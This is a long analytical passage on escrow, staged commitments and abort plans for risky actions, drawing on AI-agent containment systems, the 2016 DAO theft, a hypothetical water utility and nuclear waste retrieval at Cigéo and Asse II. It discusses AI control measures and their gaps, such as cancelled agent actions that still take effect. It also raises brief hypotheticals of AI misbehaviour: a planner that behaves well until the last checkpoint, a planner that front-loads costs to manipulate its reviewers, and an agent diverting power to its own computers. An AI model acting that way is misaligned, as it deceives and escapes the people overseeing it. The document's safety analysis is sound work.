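A hold with a deadline needs a rule for what happens if nobody responds in time. With Gmail's "undo send", an email goes out after 30 seconds unless the sender stops it. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, the blogger miclchen proposes the opposite rule for an AI agent's riskiest actions. For example, if an agent that handles recruitment tries to delete the file of a candidate who has withdrawn, the file stays until a person approves the deletion.

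Let *r* be the chance that someone reviews a held action in time, and *d* the chance that a review reveals a fault if there is one. Suppose that a reviewer who sees no fault lets the action through. A faulty action then takes effect with probability:

*release unless someone objects: 1 − rd*

*cancel unless someone confirms: r(1 − d)*

| Reviewed in time (*r*) | Fault spotted (*d*) | Released by default | Cancelled by default |
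|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The difference between the two rules is always 1 − *r*, the chance that nobody looks. Cancelling by default therefore protects the board against neglect, but not against a fault that it looks at and fails to recognise. It also stops good actions whenever nobody looks at them.

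Cancelling is sometimes the more dangerous default. If the held action is next month's order for chlorine, cancelling it after a missed deadline leaves the city without disinfectant. The board should choose the default whose result it could accept if everyone forgot about the action.

### Holding deletions, messages and money

The pseudo-delete that Weber and colleagues use in Amazon's cloud is a simple form of escrow. Their tool marks a virtual disk as deleted but leaves it in place until the administrator gives a separate "commit" command. Until then, the administrator can roll back and recover the disk. The hold has no deadline, so a forgotten disk stays in place and the customer presumably keeps paying for it.

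Outgoing messages need a different kind of store, because harm may come from a combination of steps. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a service failure. It reads log files that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message for the staff on call. Each step is reasonable, but together they may expose the key in a chat channel.

The program Cordon keeps the agent's file changes in a separate copy and holds its outgoing messages in an outbox. For each message, it records the destination and which earlier results were used in the text. At the end of the task, it checks the file changes, messages and records against a set of rules, then either releases everything or cancels it. A reviewer can read the exact messages that would be sent, which is better than reading a plan.

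Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that each led to a forbidden effect. Without protection, the agent caused the effect every time. Defences modelled on existing products stopped it in 14 tasks, detected it too late in 5 and missed it in 26, while Cordon stopped it in all 45. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, the agent succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it. However, the researchers wrote the 45 tasks themselves, and the tasks covered types of harm that the rules already described, such as a command that deletes more files than a set limit. The result shows that holding messages until the end of a task helps a program apply known rules, but not whether it helps against harms for which nobody has written a rule. Cordon also cannot hold effects that bypass it or that it cannot observe.

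*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that lets an agent's actions on outside services go ahead at once if the agent can reverse them. The program holds actions that the agent cannot reverse, along with some changes that are easy to delay, such as writing a local file. When an example agent books a holiday, it reserves the flight and hotel at once, because it can cancel them, but the confirmation email waits until no earlier work on the same booking can still change it. In tests, agents prepared 500 emails that should not go out, for instance because another step had failed. Atomix sent none of them, while a system that relied on compensation sent 400. Atomix also delivered all 500 emails in a matching set that should go out.

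Atomix relies on labels to decide which actions to hold. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave the email the wrong label, so that Atomix did not treat it as irreversible, 300 of the 500 bad emails went out. Atomix also releases held actions one after another, so if the second fails permanently, the first has already been sent.

Payment escrow is much older. Suppose the utility buys a pump from a supplier it has never dealt with. It pays an independent agent, the supplier delivers the pump, and the agent pays the supplier once the utility's engineers confirm that the pump runs. If it doesn't run, the agent returns the money to the utility. Only the payment is held back, so the engineers have a pump to test before they decide, whereas somebody who holds back an entire plan has nothing comparable to test.

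A time lock holds an action without an agent. It is a rule in a program on a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers keep in identical copies) that blocks a transfer or change until a set time. Developers of financial programs often use one to delay a rule change for a day or two after announcing it, so that users who dislike the change can withdraw their money first.

### The DAO theft of 2016

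A delay of this kind decided the outcome of a well-known theft from The DAO. This investment fund ran as a program on Ethereum, a blockchain with its own currency, ether. It had no managers, and its investors voted on what to fund. They put in about 11.5 million ether during a 28-day sale that began on 30 April 2016. Investors could leave by splitting off their share into a new "child" fund.

The function for splitting paid out before it updated the investor's balance. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares it to a cash machine that deducts money from an account only after dispensing it. On 17 June an attacker repeatedly called the function again before the first call had finished, collecting the same share each time. This moved about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund, into a child fund.

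Fortune puts the loss at roughly 60 million dollars, but the figure depends on when the ether is priced. Finextra's *DAO hack sparks crypto currency panic* reports that the price of ether fell from 21 to 15 dollars within hours of the attack. 3.6 million ether was worth 76 million dollars at the higher price and 54 million at the lower.

The attacker could not spend any of the ether yet, because a new child fund began with a creation period during which no ether could leave. On the day of the attack, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2016) told users in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* that this would hold the ether for about 27 days. The period was meant to let a new fund take in investors, but it also worked as a time lock.

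The delay left time for three responses. On 21 June a group of volunteers began using the same flaw to move the remaining money out of other thieves' reach. They transferred about 8.1 million ether to their own child funds, according to *Revisiting “The DAO”*, a history by the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

Developers also proposed a "soft fork", a change to the network's software that would make any transaction taking ether out of The DAO or its child funds invalid. It would have frozen the stolen ether without reversing anything. They planned to activate it on 30 June but dropped the plan after the blog Hacking Distributed (2016) described a flaw in it on 28 June. An attacker could have flooded the network with transactions that took work to check but, being invalid, incurred no fee.

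The third response was a "hard fork", which rewrote the balances. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) explained that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could make this decision. A vote among ether holders would set the default in Geth, the foundation's widely used software, but anyone running it could still choose the other option.

The fork took place on 20 July. Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that it moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's and the volunteers' funds into a recovery contract, and that roughly 85 percent of miners, the operators who add entries to the ledger, took part. The amount is consistent with the earlier figures of 3.6 million and 8.1 million. Investors could then exchange 100 of The DAO's tokens for 1 ether.

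The reversal on 20 July, 33 days after the theft, may have come two days before the attacker could finish withdrawing the ether. The hold was supposed to last about 27 days, but the end of the creation period only allowed the attacker to start withdrawing. Hacking Distributed estimated on 28 June that withdrawals could not start for at least another 17 days, which means 15 July at the earliest. Splitting money off from a fund also involved a seven-day wait, so the attacker presumably could not have finished before about 22 July.

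The reversal was also incomplete. Some users objected that influential supporters of the fork had their own money in The DAO, and a minority kept using the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft still stood. Buterin announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016) that the foundation backed the new ledger. That September, Fortune (2016) reported that the thief controlled about 5 percent of Ethereum Classic's tokens, worth around 7 million dollars.

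The delay worked because everybody knew about the fault within hours. The theft was visible on a public ledger, and the hold delayed only the last step, taking the money out. The time before the attack had been much less useful. Anyone could read The DAO's code during the 28-day sale. A blogger described this type of flaw on 9 June, and developers had proposed fixes by 14 June, but the members had not yet approved them when the attacker struck.

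Recovery also depended on thousands of people who had no obligation to the investors. Before relying on a delay, a reviewer should find out who would have to agree to the reversal and whether they could do so in time.

### What a delay can reveal

A contract in a drawer does nothing to the pipes, so the pipes provide no evidence about the contract. Let *F* be the event that a held plan has a serious fault, and *E* whatever the board observes in its network during the hold. Since the plan has no effects yet, *E* is equally likely either way:

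*if P(E | F) = P(E | not F), then P(F | E) = P(F)*

After sixty quiet days, the board should consider the plan as risky as it did on the first day. It may well feel more confident, because people tend to take an uneventful wait as a good sign. Only a closer look at the plan or news from outside can justify a change of mind.

A closer look catches faults that people can recognise on sight, such as a confidential salary in an email to a candidate. More time helps if the reviewers have been too busy to read properly. But if they don't know the chemistry needed to recognise the resin's fault, they will still miss it on day sixty. This is usual when the planner is more capable than its reviewers.

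In the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error typically entered about a fifth of the way through, and the failure appeared after a further two thirds of the run. An outbox that held every action until the end would have given the agents most of the run to find the error, but they mostly ignored the visible evidence of it. Wang and colleagues think independent judges who read that evidence would have caught many of these errors, which suggests that someone other than the author of a held action should review it.

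News from outside does not depend on the reviewers' ability, but it arrives at its own pace. Suppose that a useful report about the resin, perhaps from a city that has used it for longer, turns up at random about once every five years. The chance of at least one report during a hold of *T* years is:

*1 − e^(−T/5)*

The chance that a report arrives from another city that has used the resin is about 3 percent during a sixty-day hold. The board would have to wait three and a half years for an even chance. If the planner invented the resin for this job, no other city has used it, so no such report will arrive however long the board waits.

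### Announcements, stale orders and long queues

People can react to an action before it takes effect. The price of ether fell while the stolen ether could not move, and the later fork did not compensate anyone who had sold at 15 dollars. If the utility announces that it will publish its map in sixty days, repair firms may hire staff and residents near the pumping stations may protest. Keeping the hold secret avoids this, but it excludes outsiders who might know what is wrong with the plan.

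An AI agent may act as if a held action had already taken effect. For example, miclchen points out that an agent may send a second email that refers to one still being held. Atomix reduces this risk by telling the agent that the first email is still in the queue. The agent then has to plan for a reviewer either approving or rejecting that email.

The reasons for approving a held action may also no longer apply by the time it takes effect. Mohammadi and colleagues' system, Atomix, therefore records what each task read before it acted. If another task changes any of that information in the meantime, Atomix cancels the waiting actions, and the agent has to start again from current information. The method depends on a complete record. When the records covered too little, the researchers counted 66 conflicting changes in 200 trials.

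A human reviewer could do the same by attaching a list of assumptions to each held action and cancelling the action if any of them fails. The approval should be narrow. In Cordon, each approval covers one action to one destination within a set period, so nobody can reuse it for a similar action.

Queues can also lead to hasty review. miclchen guesses that a person could review twenty routine agent actions in two to five minutes, or 6 to 15 seconds each. That may be enough to spot an email to the wrong person, but nobody can judge an unfamiliar chemical in 15 seconds. People who have approved hundreds of harmless actions may also stop reading them. The Cordon tests do not measure how serious this is, because Chen and colleagues fixed the pattern of approvals and refusals in advance. A sensible precaution is to hold only actions that the board could not undo.

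Many physical steps can be held only before they begin. The utility can lock the dosing pumps for sixty days. Once the pumps have run for an hour, it can still stop them, but the resin already in the mains keeps moving and hardening. A half-treated pipe therefore cannot be kept unchanged indefinitely the way an unsent email can.

### Holding the resin contract

Step B, the ten-year contract for the resin, suits escrow better than the other steps because nothing physical has to happen until the parties sign. The board could sign now with a right to withdraw within sixty days, or it could ask the supplier for a signed offer that stays open for sixty days and lapses unless the board accepts it. The board should ask for the offer, because a lost letter or a cancelled meeting could make it miss the withdrawal deadline and commit the utility for ten years, whereas if the offer lapses, the utility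 goes on losing water as it has for years. The board should pay any deposit to an escrow agent who returns it if the offer lapses.

Waiting costs money, so the board should estimate whether the hold is worth it:

*P(fault) × P(someone notices in time, given a fault) × loss avoided > cost of waiting*

Suppose the leaks cost 20,000 euros a day. The plan would halve them, so sixty days of delay cost 600,000 euros. Suppose also that the contract has a 20 percent chance of being a serious mistake that would cost 15 million euros. The hold pays for itself only if the chance of noticing the mistake within sixty days is above 600,000 ÷ (0.2 × 15,000,000), or 20 percent.

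Outside news would contribute about 3 percent on the earlier assumption. The rest has to come from work the board organises during the hold, and without that work there is little reason to delay the decision. Its lawyers can read the termination clause, its accountants can check whether the supplier is likely to survive for ten years, and a laboratory can age samples of the resin in pieces of old pipe. These checks could well uncover a bad price or a weak supplier. The laboratory might catch a fault in the resin if its ageing method resembles eight years underground.

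The supplier may start preparing during the sixty days. The offer should state that the supplier does so at its own risk, and the supplier will probably charge for that. The offer should also lapse early if assumptions behind it, such as the measured leakage or the length of old main still in use, change. The planner's records should show the contract as pending, so that nothing else in the plan proceeds as if the resin were on its way.

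Accepting the offer ends only the hold on the contract. The board should keep a separate hold on the first dose, with its own staff in control of the pump keys, because it can pay to leave the contract but cannot remove hardened resin from the mains.

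## Staged commitments: carrying out a plan in parts

A signed offer in a drawer cannot show the board how resin behaves in old iron pipe. To find out, the utility has to put resin into a pipe. A staged commitment lets it do so on a small scale before the board decides about the rest:

1. The utility carries out a first part of the plan, such as dosing one district of 500 households.
2. Its staff measure the effects for a fixed period.
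3. The board compares the results with a rule it wrote before the first part began, and either continues or stops.
4. If the board continues, the utility carries out a larger part and the cycle starts again.

This works only if any fault appears before the observation ends and the other districts behave like the first.

The utility must also be able to undo the first stage or bear its loss. Resin hardens after two days, so the utility cannot undo a stage of step C. If new mains cost 10,000 euros per household, replacing them in a district of 500 households would use up the whole 5 million euros that the board allowed for reversals. The work would also take much longer than thirty days, so the board would have to accept temporary pipes along the pavement in the meantime. Harm to the residents' health is not an acceptable loss, so a laboratory should test the resin for toxicity before the first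 dose, and the residents should know about the trial and have another source of drinking water.

Some plans don't divide up like this, and a plan that is dangerous when half-finished needs a prepared way to abandon it.

### Writing the rule before the first stage

The board might write that the utility may dose a second district with the resin on day 600 if every daily sample from forty taps has met the legal standard, leakage at night has fallen by at least 30 percent, and no valve has stuck. A missing measurement would count as a failure, and dosing would stop if the board never met to decide.

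The board should write down the target early because people reinterpret results once they have spent money. If leakage falls by 22 percent, for example, someone is likely to suggest that 20 percent would have been a sensible target.

The rule should also limit how many times a trial can be repeated. If a faulty resin has a 50 percent chance of passing each trial and the utility can repeat failed trials, the resin has a 94 percent chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of passing at least once in four trials. The utility's own staff should take the samples, although even untampered samples would not expose a planner that behaves well until the last checkpoint.

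### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In the 1970s, economists worked out when it is better to delay an irreversible step. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) studied the development of natural areas in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry (1974) reached a similar result for investment decisions. In an example of their argument, an irreversible action earns €2 million if the board takes it now. Later it either earns another €10 million or loses €8 million, with equal probability.

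| Choice | Now | Later | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 2 | +10 or −8 | 3 |
| Wait, learn which case it is, act only if it is good | 0 | +10 or 0 | 5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then act | 0 | +10 or −8 | 1 |

By waiting, the board gives up 2 but avoids an expected loss of 4. If it learns nothing in the meantime, it gives up the 2 for no benefit. Henry warned against replacing an uncertain result with its average. Here the average later result is +1, so a board that treated it as certain would compare 3 with 1, act immediately, and overlook the option worth 5.

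Real trials detect a bad case only some of the time. Let *q* be the chance that a bad case reveals itself during the wait, and assume that a good case never looks bad. Waiting then earns:

*½ × 10 − ½ × (1 − q) × 8 = 1 + 4q*

This is more than 3 only if *q* is above one half. In this example, a trial that would miss most bad outcomes is worse than no trial, because the board loses by waiting and, if the plan is bad, usually goes ahead with it anyway.

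The calculation changes if the board can reverse the action. If it acts now and can undo a bad result at a cost of *c* before losing the 8, it earns:

*2 + ½ × 10 − ½ × c = 7 − c/2*

When *c* is below 4, this is better than waiting, even with perfect learning. The staff therefore have little reason to proceed slowly with step A, the valve software, if they can easily reinstall the old version and will notice trouble in time.

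In the simplest version of the argument, the board learns just by letting time pass. But nobody else may be using the resin, in which case the board learns only if the utility tries it. If the utility doses a tenth of the city first, and the trial always reveals a bad case, it earns the equivalent of 3 on that tenth and 5 on the remainder:

*0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.8*

That is almost as good as learning without any loss. The result assumes that gains and losses grow in proportion to the area dosed, and that *q* is 1. The second assumption is much too optimistic for a short trial in one district.

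### How much one district can reveal

A fault can escape a trial because it appears late or because it affects few people. To describe a late fault, assume that it is equally likely to appear on any day if it has not appeared already, with an average delay of 200 days. To describe a rare one, assume that it affects each household independently with probability *p*. For a stage of *t* days or *n* households, the chances of seeing the fault are:

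*late fault: 1 − e^(−t/200)*

*rare fault: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

| Fault | Stage | Chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Appears after 200 days on average | 30 days | 13.9% |
| Same | 139 days | 50% |
| Same | 600 days | 95% |
| Affects 1 household in 1,000 | 500 households | 39.4% |
| Same | 3,000 households | 95% |
| Affects 1 in 1,000, each after 200 days on average | 500 households for 30 days | 6.7% |

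In the earlier example, waiting earns only 1.56 if the chance of detection is 13.9 percent. The board would need to watch the trial for 139 days before it was as good as acting immediately.

An uneventful trial provides some evidence, unlike an uneventful period of escrow. If the board starts with a 20 percent suspicion that the resin has the late fault, 30 clean days reduce it to 17.7 percent, and 600 clean days reduce it to 1.2 percent. These figures are optimistic, though, because the formula assumes the fault could appear from the first day, and a resin that breaks down only after eight years underground will pass any 600-day trial.

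People must also be able to tell a case caused by the resin from ordinary illness. If 2 percent of households report stomach trouble in an ordinary month, about ten households in the district will report it even without the resin, and nobody would pay attention to an eleventh.

A stage large enough to detect the rare fault would be too expensive to reverse. Re-piping 3,000 households would cost 30 million euros, six times the board's limit. A stage of 500 households stays within the limit, but even if none of them has a problem, the board can be 95 percent confident only that any fault affects no more than about 1 household in 170. In a city of 100,000 households, a fault just below that rate would affect nearly 600.

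The board can get more information from the same district by looking for a sign that appears before illness. If traces of resin show up in tap water long before anyone falls ill, every household supplies a useful measurement. The board can also choose a district with the oldest pipes and the most corrosive water, where a fault should appear sooner. Both methods require the engineers to have some idea of what could go wrong. For harms that nobody has thought of, the board can rely only on the number of households it includes and the number of days it waits.

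The speed of expansion matters as much as the size of the first stage. Suppose the utility starts with 500 households and begins a new stage every 30 days, each twice as large as the last. By day 200, when the late fault would on average appear in the first district, the utility has started seven stages and dosed the water of 63,500 households. If it waits 600 days between stages, it starts the seventh after almost ten years, when the resin contract has nearly run out.

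### Effects that appear only at full scale

The utility's fallback for a damaged district is to supply it by tanker. If ten tankers can serve 500 households, a company with sixty can serve 3,000. That is enough for the first few districts, but at some point more households might need water than the tankers can supply, because one bad batch of resin could cut off several districts at once. The board should calculate the stage at which each of its fallbacks would fall short and, before that stage, either buy more capacity or stop.

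Thresholds cause a different problem. Suppose the pressure in the old trunk main is 6 bar, each dosed district raises it by 0.2 bar because less water leaks out, and the weakest section bursts above 8 bar. After ten districts, the pressure is 8 bar and the main is intact. The eleventh district bursts it. The board would be badly wrong to treat the first ten successes as strong evidence that the eleventh district would be safe, because none of them raised the pressure above the limit.

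London's Millennium Bridge had a threshold of this kind. It swayed sideways when crowds walked over it at its opening in June 2000. In later tests, engineers sent more and more people across. The sway stayed small up to roughly 160 walkers and then grew quickly.

If the engineers know which quantity is approaching a limit, they can track the remaining margin and stop in time. Here, a gauge on the trunk main would be enough. If they don't know, the earlier stages can't show them what the last one will do, because the final doubling always takes the network into conditions that nobody has observed. The board should therefore not treat the end of a staged plan as a formality.

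### Why stopping gets harder

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can still change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Carrying out a plan in stages is an attempt to learn sooner, but as people learn from each stage, they also come to depend more on what has been put in place.

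Money already spent can lead a board to complete a bad plan, even if the board avoids the familiar mistake of continuing because stopping would "waste" it. Suppose a plan costs 10 million euros in total and brings benefits of 6 million, so no sensible board would approve it as a whole. The first stage costs 5 million and is useless by itself. Once the utility has paid for it, the remaining 5 million buys benefits worth 6 million, and the board is right to continue. A planner who puts the unproductive costs first can therefore lead the board, through a series of correct decisions, into a plan it would have refused.

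The board can protect itself by asking for the total before the first stage and by preferring stages that are useful on their own. Step C is useful on its own, because a dosed district saves water even if the utility never doses another.

People can come to depend on a plan without spending money on it. After ten districts, the utility may have closed a pumping station it no longer needs and laid off its leak-repair crews. The city may have let builders connect new homes because there was water to spare. Stopping then would cause a shortage that stopping after the first district would not have caused. At every checkpoint, the board should estimate how much harm and expense stopping that day would cause, and compare this with its previous estimate. If they are growing faster than the board is learning about the plan's effects, the utility should expand more slowly.

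Collingridge advised favouring options whose mistakes can be discovered quickly and corrected easily, even when another option looks better. This is reasonable for a reviewer who knows less than the planner, because the reviewer can judge how hard a mistake would be to correct more easily than whether the planner has estimated the benefits accurately.

### Reversing a decision and retrieving waste

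People who plan the burial of radioactive waste have had to think about stages that last longer than a career. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency distinguishes reversibility, the ability to reverse decisions, from retrievability, the ability to recover the waste. For example, a government can cancel the extension of a repository without moving any waste, and a crew can remove a faulty package without a change of policy. The agency's final report on the subject also discusses how far designers should make retrieval easier, and for how long.

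The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency also published a retrievability scale as a tool for public discussion, after testing it with people in several countries. It follows a package through the life of a repository:

| Where the package is | What retrieval takes |
|---|---|
| In a store, awaiting burial | Loading it onto a vehicle |
| In an open disposal cell | Running the placement process backwards |
| In a sealed cell | Removing the seal first |
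| In a sealed part of the repository | Clearing filled tunnels and restoring ventilation |
| In a closed repository | Digging new access from the surface |
| In the repository in the distant future | Mining waste whose container may have decayed |

Each stage makes retrieval harder, but it also brings the site closer to final closure. In *L’évaluation de la demande d’autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo*, a report for the French parliament's technology assessment office, Amblard and Salmon (2026) explain that the site reaches its best passive safety only after that closure. Until then, people have to keep it safe through monitoring, maintenance and repairs. Keeping the repository open preserves the option of retrieval, but it requires competent staff and working equipment every year. Handling the packages again also risks dropped loads, fires and explosions.

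### France's legal requirement

Cigéo is a planned repository in a layer of clay about 500 metres below ground, near the village of Bure in eastern France. Andra, the national radioactive waste agency, wants to put 83,000 cubic metres of the most dangerous waste there. French law requires the repository to be reversible. *Avis n° 2025-AV-016* (2025), an opinion from the nuclear safety regulator ASNR, reproduces the legal definition. Successive generations must be able either to continue building and operating the repository or to reassess earlier choices and change how they manage the waste. Andra has to build gradually, keep the design adaptable and operate the site flexibly. Waste packages must also be retrievable, but only for a period consistent with the plan for operating and closing the site.

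The law therefore preserves a choice for roughly a century. Amblard and Salmon recount that, during the debate on the 2016 version, the deputy Jean-Yves Le Déaut spoke of a hundred years in which later generations could stop, continue or modify the project. Ronan Dantec, a senator who opposed the bill, warned that its definition of reversibility might be vague. He had a point, because a government could exercise reversibility in the legal sense by digging no more tunnels, even if it left all the buried waste in place. Amblard and Salmon think that, in practice, reversibility depends above all on being able to get the waste packages out.

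Swiss law also requires that retrieval remain possible. In *We do not expect the need to retrieve the radioactive waste*, an interview published by Nagra, the Swiss disposal organisation, the mining engineer Thorsten Steils says that crews could retrieve the waste with mostly the same machines and processes used to place it.

Andra's current schedule for Cigéo runs as follows, according to ASNR:

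| Planned date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2028 | Earthworks begin |
| About 2035 | Digging of shafts and ramps begins |
| About 2040 | Nuclear buildings and first cells for intermediate-level waste |
| About 2045 | First cells for high-level waste |
| About 2050 | First waste arrives, in a pilot phase |
| About 2150 | Dismantling and closure |

Andra applied for permission to create the repository in January 2023. In its opinion of 25 November 2025, ASNR found the safety case mature enough for this stage. It asked for more work on fire, explosions, the seals and waste embedded in bitumen, but considered none of these gaps a reason to refuse permission.

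A public inquiry from 18 May to 16 July 2026 drew 3,166 contributions. Of these, 1,528 were favourable and 1,548 unfavourable, according to La Gazette France's *Enquête publique Cigéo*. The inquiry commission nevertheless supported the project in September, with two reservations. It wants Andra's reversibility reviews to go to Parliament every five years, and it wants the pilot phase limited to 6,000 packages and a smaller underground area. The government has yet to issue the decree authorising the repository. La Gazette France expects the decree in 2027.

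### A pilot phase with a vote at the end

The pilot phase is a staged commitment written into law. Andra will test the site without radioactive waste, then place waste in it for about five years and practise retrieving packages. At the end of the phase, Andra submits a report, which goes to Parliament's assessment office with opinions from ASNR and a national scientific commission, according to Anccli (2025), an association of local committees that follow nuclear sites. Parliament then decides whether the project may continue. In another paper, Anccli (2025) notes that no other French nuclear installation faces such a decision after its authorisation.

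Until 2016, as Amblard and Salmon explain, Parliament had to pass a law before the government could authorise the repository. Now Parliament's first binding decision comes after the pilot phase, in the mid-2050s at the earliest. By then, Andra will have dug all the shafts and ramps and about 20 percent of the final underground area. As in Collingridge's dilemma, members of Parliament will know far more than they would have known before construction, but stopping will cost far more.

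ASNR wants intermediate milestones before 2050, and it can set hold points at which Andra needs its consent before starting certain work. Amblard and Salmon suggest that the assessment office carry out a further review around 2040, which would include how reversibility would work in practice. These earlier checkpoints seem well worth having because Andra will not have buried any waste by then.

ASNR describes Andra's objectives and success criteria for the pilot phase as satisfactory in general but still preliminary. Andra should finalize them before it has results to defend, and it has time to do so because the first waste is more than twenty years away.

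Stopping would also carry risks. ASNR warns that stopping and restarting a nuclear installation is a sensitive time for safety and for keeping skilled staff. It therefore wants preparations for full operation to begin during the pilot phase, to avoid a gap in the work. The safety argument is sound, but early preparation weakens the checkpoint, because Parliament will find it hard to refuse or even delay full operation if everybody has prepared for it and a pause is dangerous.

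### What five years of waste can test

Andra's pilot phase leaves out some of the waste most likely to behave differently from the packages it includes. Andra plans to place six types of intermediate-level package and three types of high-level package that give off little heat. Amblard and Salmon give 2080 as the earliest date for high-level waste, presumably meaning the hotter packages, so the pilot phase would end long before anybody could observe those packages underground. Andra also does not intend to include the bitumen waste, which makes up 18 percent of the packages in the planned inventory. ASNR still wants a better analysis of extreme heating scenarios for this waste.

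The length of the pilot phase also limits what it can reveal. If a fault in the containment took 500 years on average to appear, with the same constant daily chance as in the resin example, a five-year pilot would have a 1 percent chance of revealing it. A century of operation would raise this to only 18 percent. The 500-year figure is invented, but any fault that develops over centuries gives a similar result. Even with a pilot phase, France has to rely on forecasts of containment over many thousands of years. These are based on its understanding of the clay, which Andra has studied in an underground laboratory at Bure since 2000. ASNR considers that understanding good enough for this stage.

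The pilot can test retrieval itself much better, at least while the packages are new. Amblard and Salmon write that for more than a hundred years, the structure of the disposal cells must withstand pressure from the clay, the remote-controlled machinery must work, and there must be enough room to grip each package. The packages will also rust on the outside, which makes them harder to pull out, although robots might be able to clean them first.

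ASNR adds that Andra must include its corrosion research in the safety case for retrieval. The first cement filling that Andra proposed for the space around the high-level cells led to significant corrosion, and work on alternatives has not progressed far. Andra must also show that it can control the risk of explosion in the cells, since some waste gives off hydrogen. A successful retrieval five years after burial would be encouraging but would not show that a crew could do the same after ninety years of corrosion and pressure.

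Retrieving the waste would also require money. Boursorama's *Déchets nucléaires* (2026), a news agency report on the inquiry, puts the cost of Cigéo at 33.36 billion euros and lists the retrieval of packages among the items without funding. If France does not set money aside for retrieval, a later generation will have the right to retrieve the waste but will have to pay for it themselves.

### Asse II: retrieving waste that nobody meant to retrieve

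Germany has already decided to retrieve radioactive waste from Asse II, an old salt mine in Lower Saxony that was not designed for retrieval. Between 1967 and 1978, the mine's operators buried about 126,000 drums and other containers of low- and intermediate-level waste there. Officially it was a research site for testing disposal methods, but in practice it became the country's main dump for such waste. Workers stacked the drums in the early years, but later they tipped many of them into the chambers from loading vehicles and covered them with salt.

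Salt water has been flowing into the mine since 1988, at roughly 12 cubic metres a day for much of that time. In 2009, the Federal Office for Radiation Protection took over the site. It compared filling the mine with the waste still inside, moving the waste deeper, and bringing it to the surface. In January 2010, it concluded that retrieval was the best option, because it did not expect to be able to prove that waste left in the mine would stay safely contained. In 2013, the German parliament made retrieval before closure a legal requirement.

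The water appeared ten years after the last drum went in, so even a long pause after the first few thousand drums might not have revealed the problem. But a pause would have limited the number of drums, and stacking them with room for a gripper would have made each one easier to remove. The operator now needs a new shaft, remote-controlled machinery for opening the chambers, and somewhere to treat and store what comes out. In its 2020 plan, it scheduled retrieval to start in 2033, 55 years after the last delivery.

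The 2013 law also requires the operator to abandon retrieval if the danger to workers or the public becomes unacceptable. The operator would then have to close the mine as safely as possible with the drums still inside.

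## Abort plans and fallbacks that are always available

The drums at Asse II stay where they are while the operator decides what to do with them. Other plans start processes that continue after everyone has stopped working on the plan. A reviewer of such a plan needs an abort plan, a prepared sequence that ends the plan partway through and leaves little lasting effect.

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI builds self-replicating machines to paint a car pink, and the machines outlast the AI. An AI with an abort button as well as a shutdown button would have designed the machines so that, at any moment, one command could make all of them destroy themselves, including the copies. The part of the plan already carried out and the abort sequence should together change the world very little.

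The AI has to build in the stop command from the start, because nobody can add it to machines that have already spread. The command also has to work almost perfectly. If one in a million of a billion machines fails to respond, a thousand survive, and if their number doubles every hour, there are a billion again after 20 hours. It would be safer if each machine stopped unless it received a fresh permission every few minutes, since a machine with a broken receiver would then stop too. Chemical plants often use the same principle. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) explains that engineers commonly design safety systems so that a loss of power or signal moves the process towards its safe state.

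### Stopping the planner, stopping the effects, cleaning up

At the water utility, "stop the plan" could mean any of three things:

| Action | What the staff do | What continues anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the planner | Cut off its access to the utility's computers | The pumps follow the dosing schedule it has already sent |
| Stop the effects | Lock the dosing pumps | Resin already in the mains moves on and hardens |
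| Clean up | Flush the mains and refill them | Anyone who drank the water has still drunk it |

Cleaning up may rely on rollback or compensation, which have the same limits here as elsewhere. In some cases, cleaning up is the only part of an abort plan that matters. Perez imagines an AI agent that diverts electricity to its own computers and so shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants. Their capacity takes several days to return, and until then the population has no other supply.

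### Does a stop command stop an AI agent's actions?

Even in ordinary software, one of the first two kinds of stopping can happen without the other. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks that developers use to build AI agents. In one test, Khan cancelled a run while a tool was still working and then checked whether the tool's action took effect anyway. In at least one setup of each framework, the action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

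Whether the cancel command worked depended on details that an operator would not normally see. In three of the frameworks, the same command worked if the programmer had written the tool so that the framework could interrupt it, and failed if the tool ran on a separate thread.

Pausing for approval had a similar gap. If an agent requested two actions at once and only one needed approval, the framework paused that one and carried out the other. Khan ran four language models on three tasks likely to cause this, in which the consequential action did not have to wait for the approval step. The action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, so a reviewer who then clicked "reject" was too late to stop it. The rate in everyday use is probably much lower, because on customer service tasks that Khan had not written, the models mostly made one change at a time.

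Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every outside action has to pass through. After a cancellation, it blocks the run's remaining actions. In the tests it blocked all the failures, including all 215 late actions. But it can only block what passes through it, and Khan both built and tested it. The practical lesson for a reviewer is that the stop should be placed where the agent's commands reach the pumps, not inside the agent's own software.

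The common protocols do not guarantee that cancelling work will stop it. *Airlock* (2026), which compares the controls that agent systems offer, quotes the rules of the Model Context Protocol, under which a program that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The message on the screen can also be wrong. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a program that Joshi built to run AI agents. It displayed and stored a model's reply as complete, although the connection had closed with no sign that the model had finished. The program also failed at least part of Joshi's check that a stop holds everywhere.

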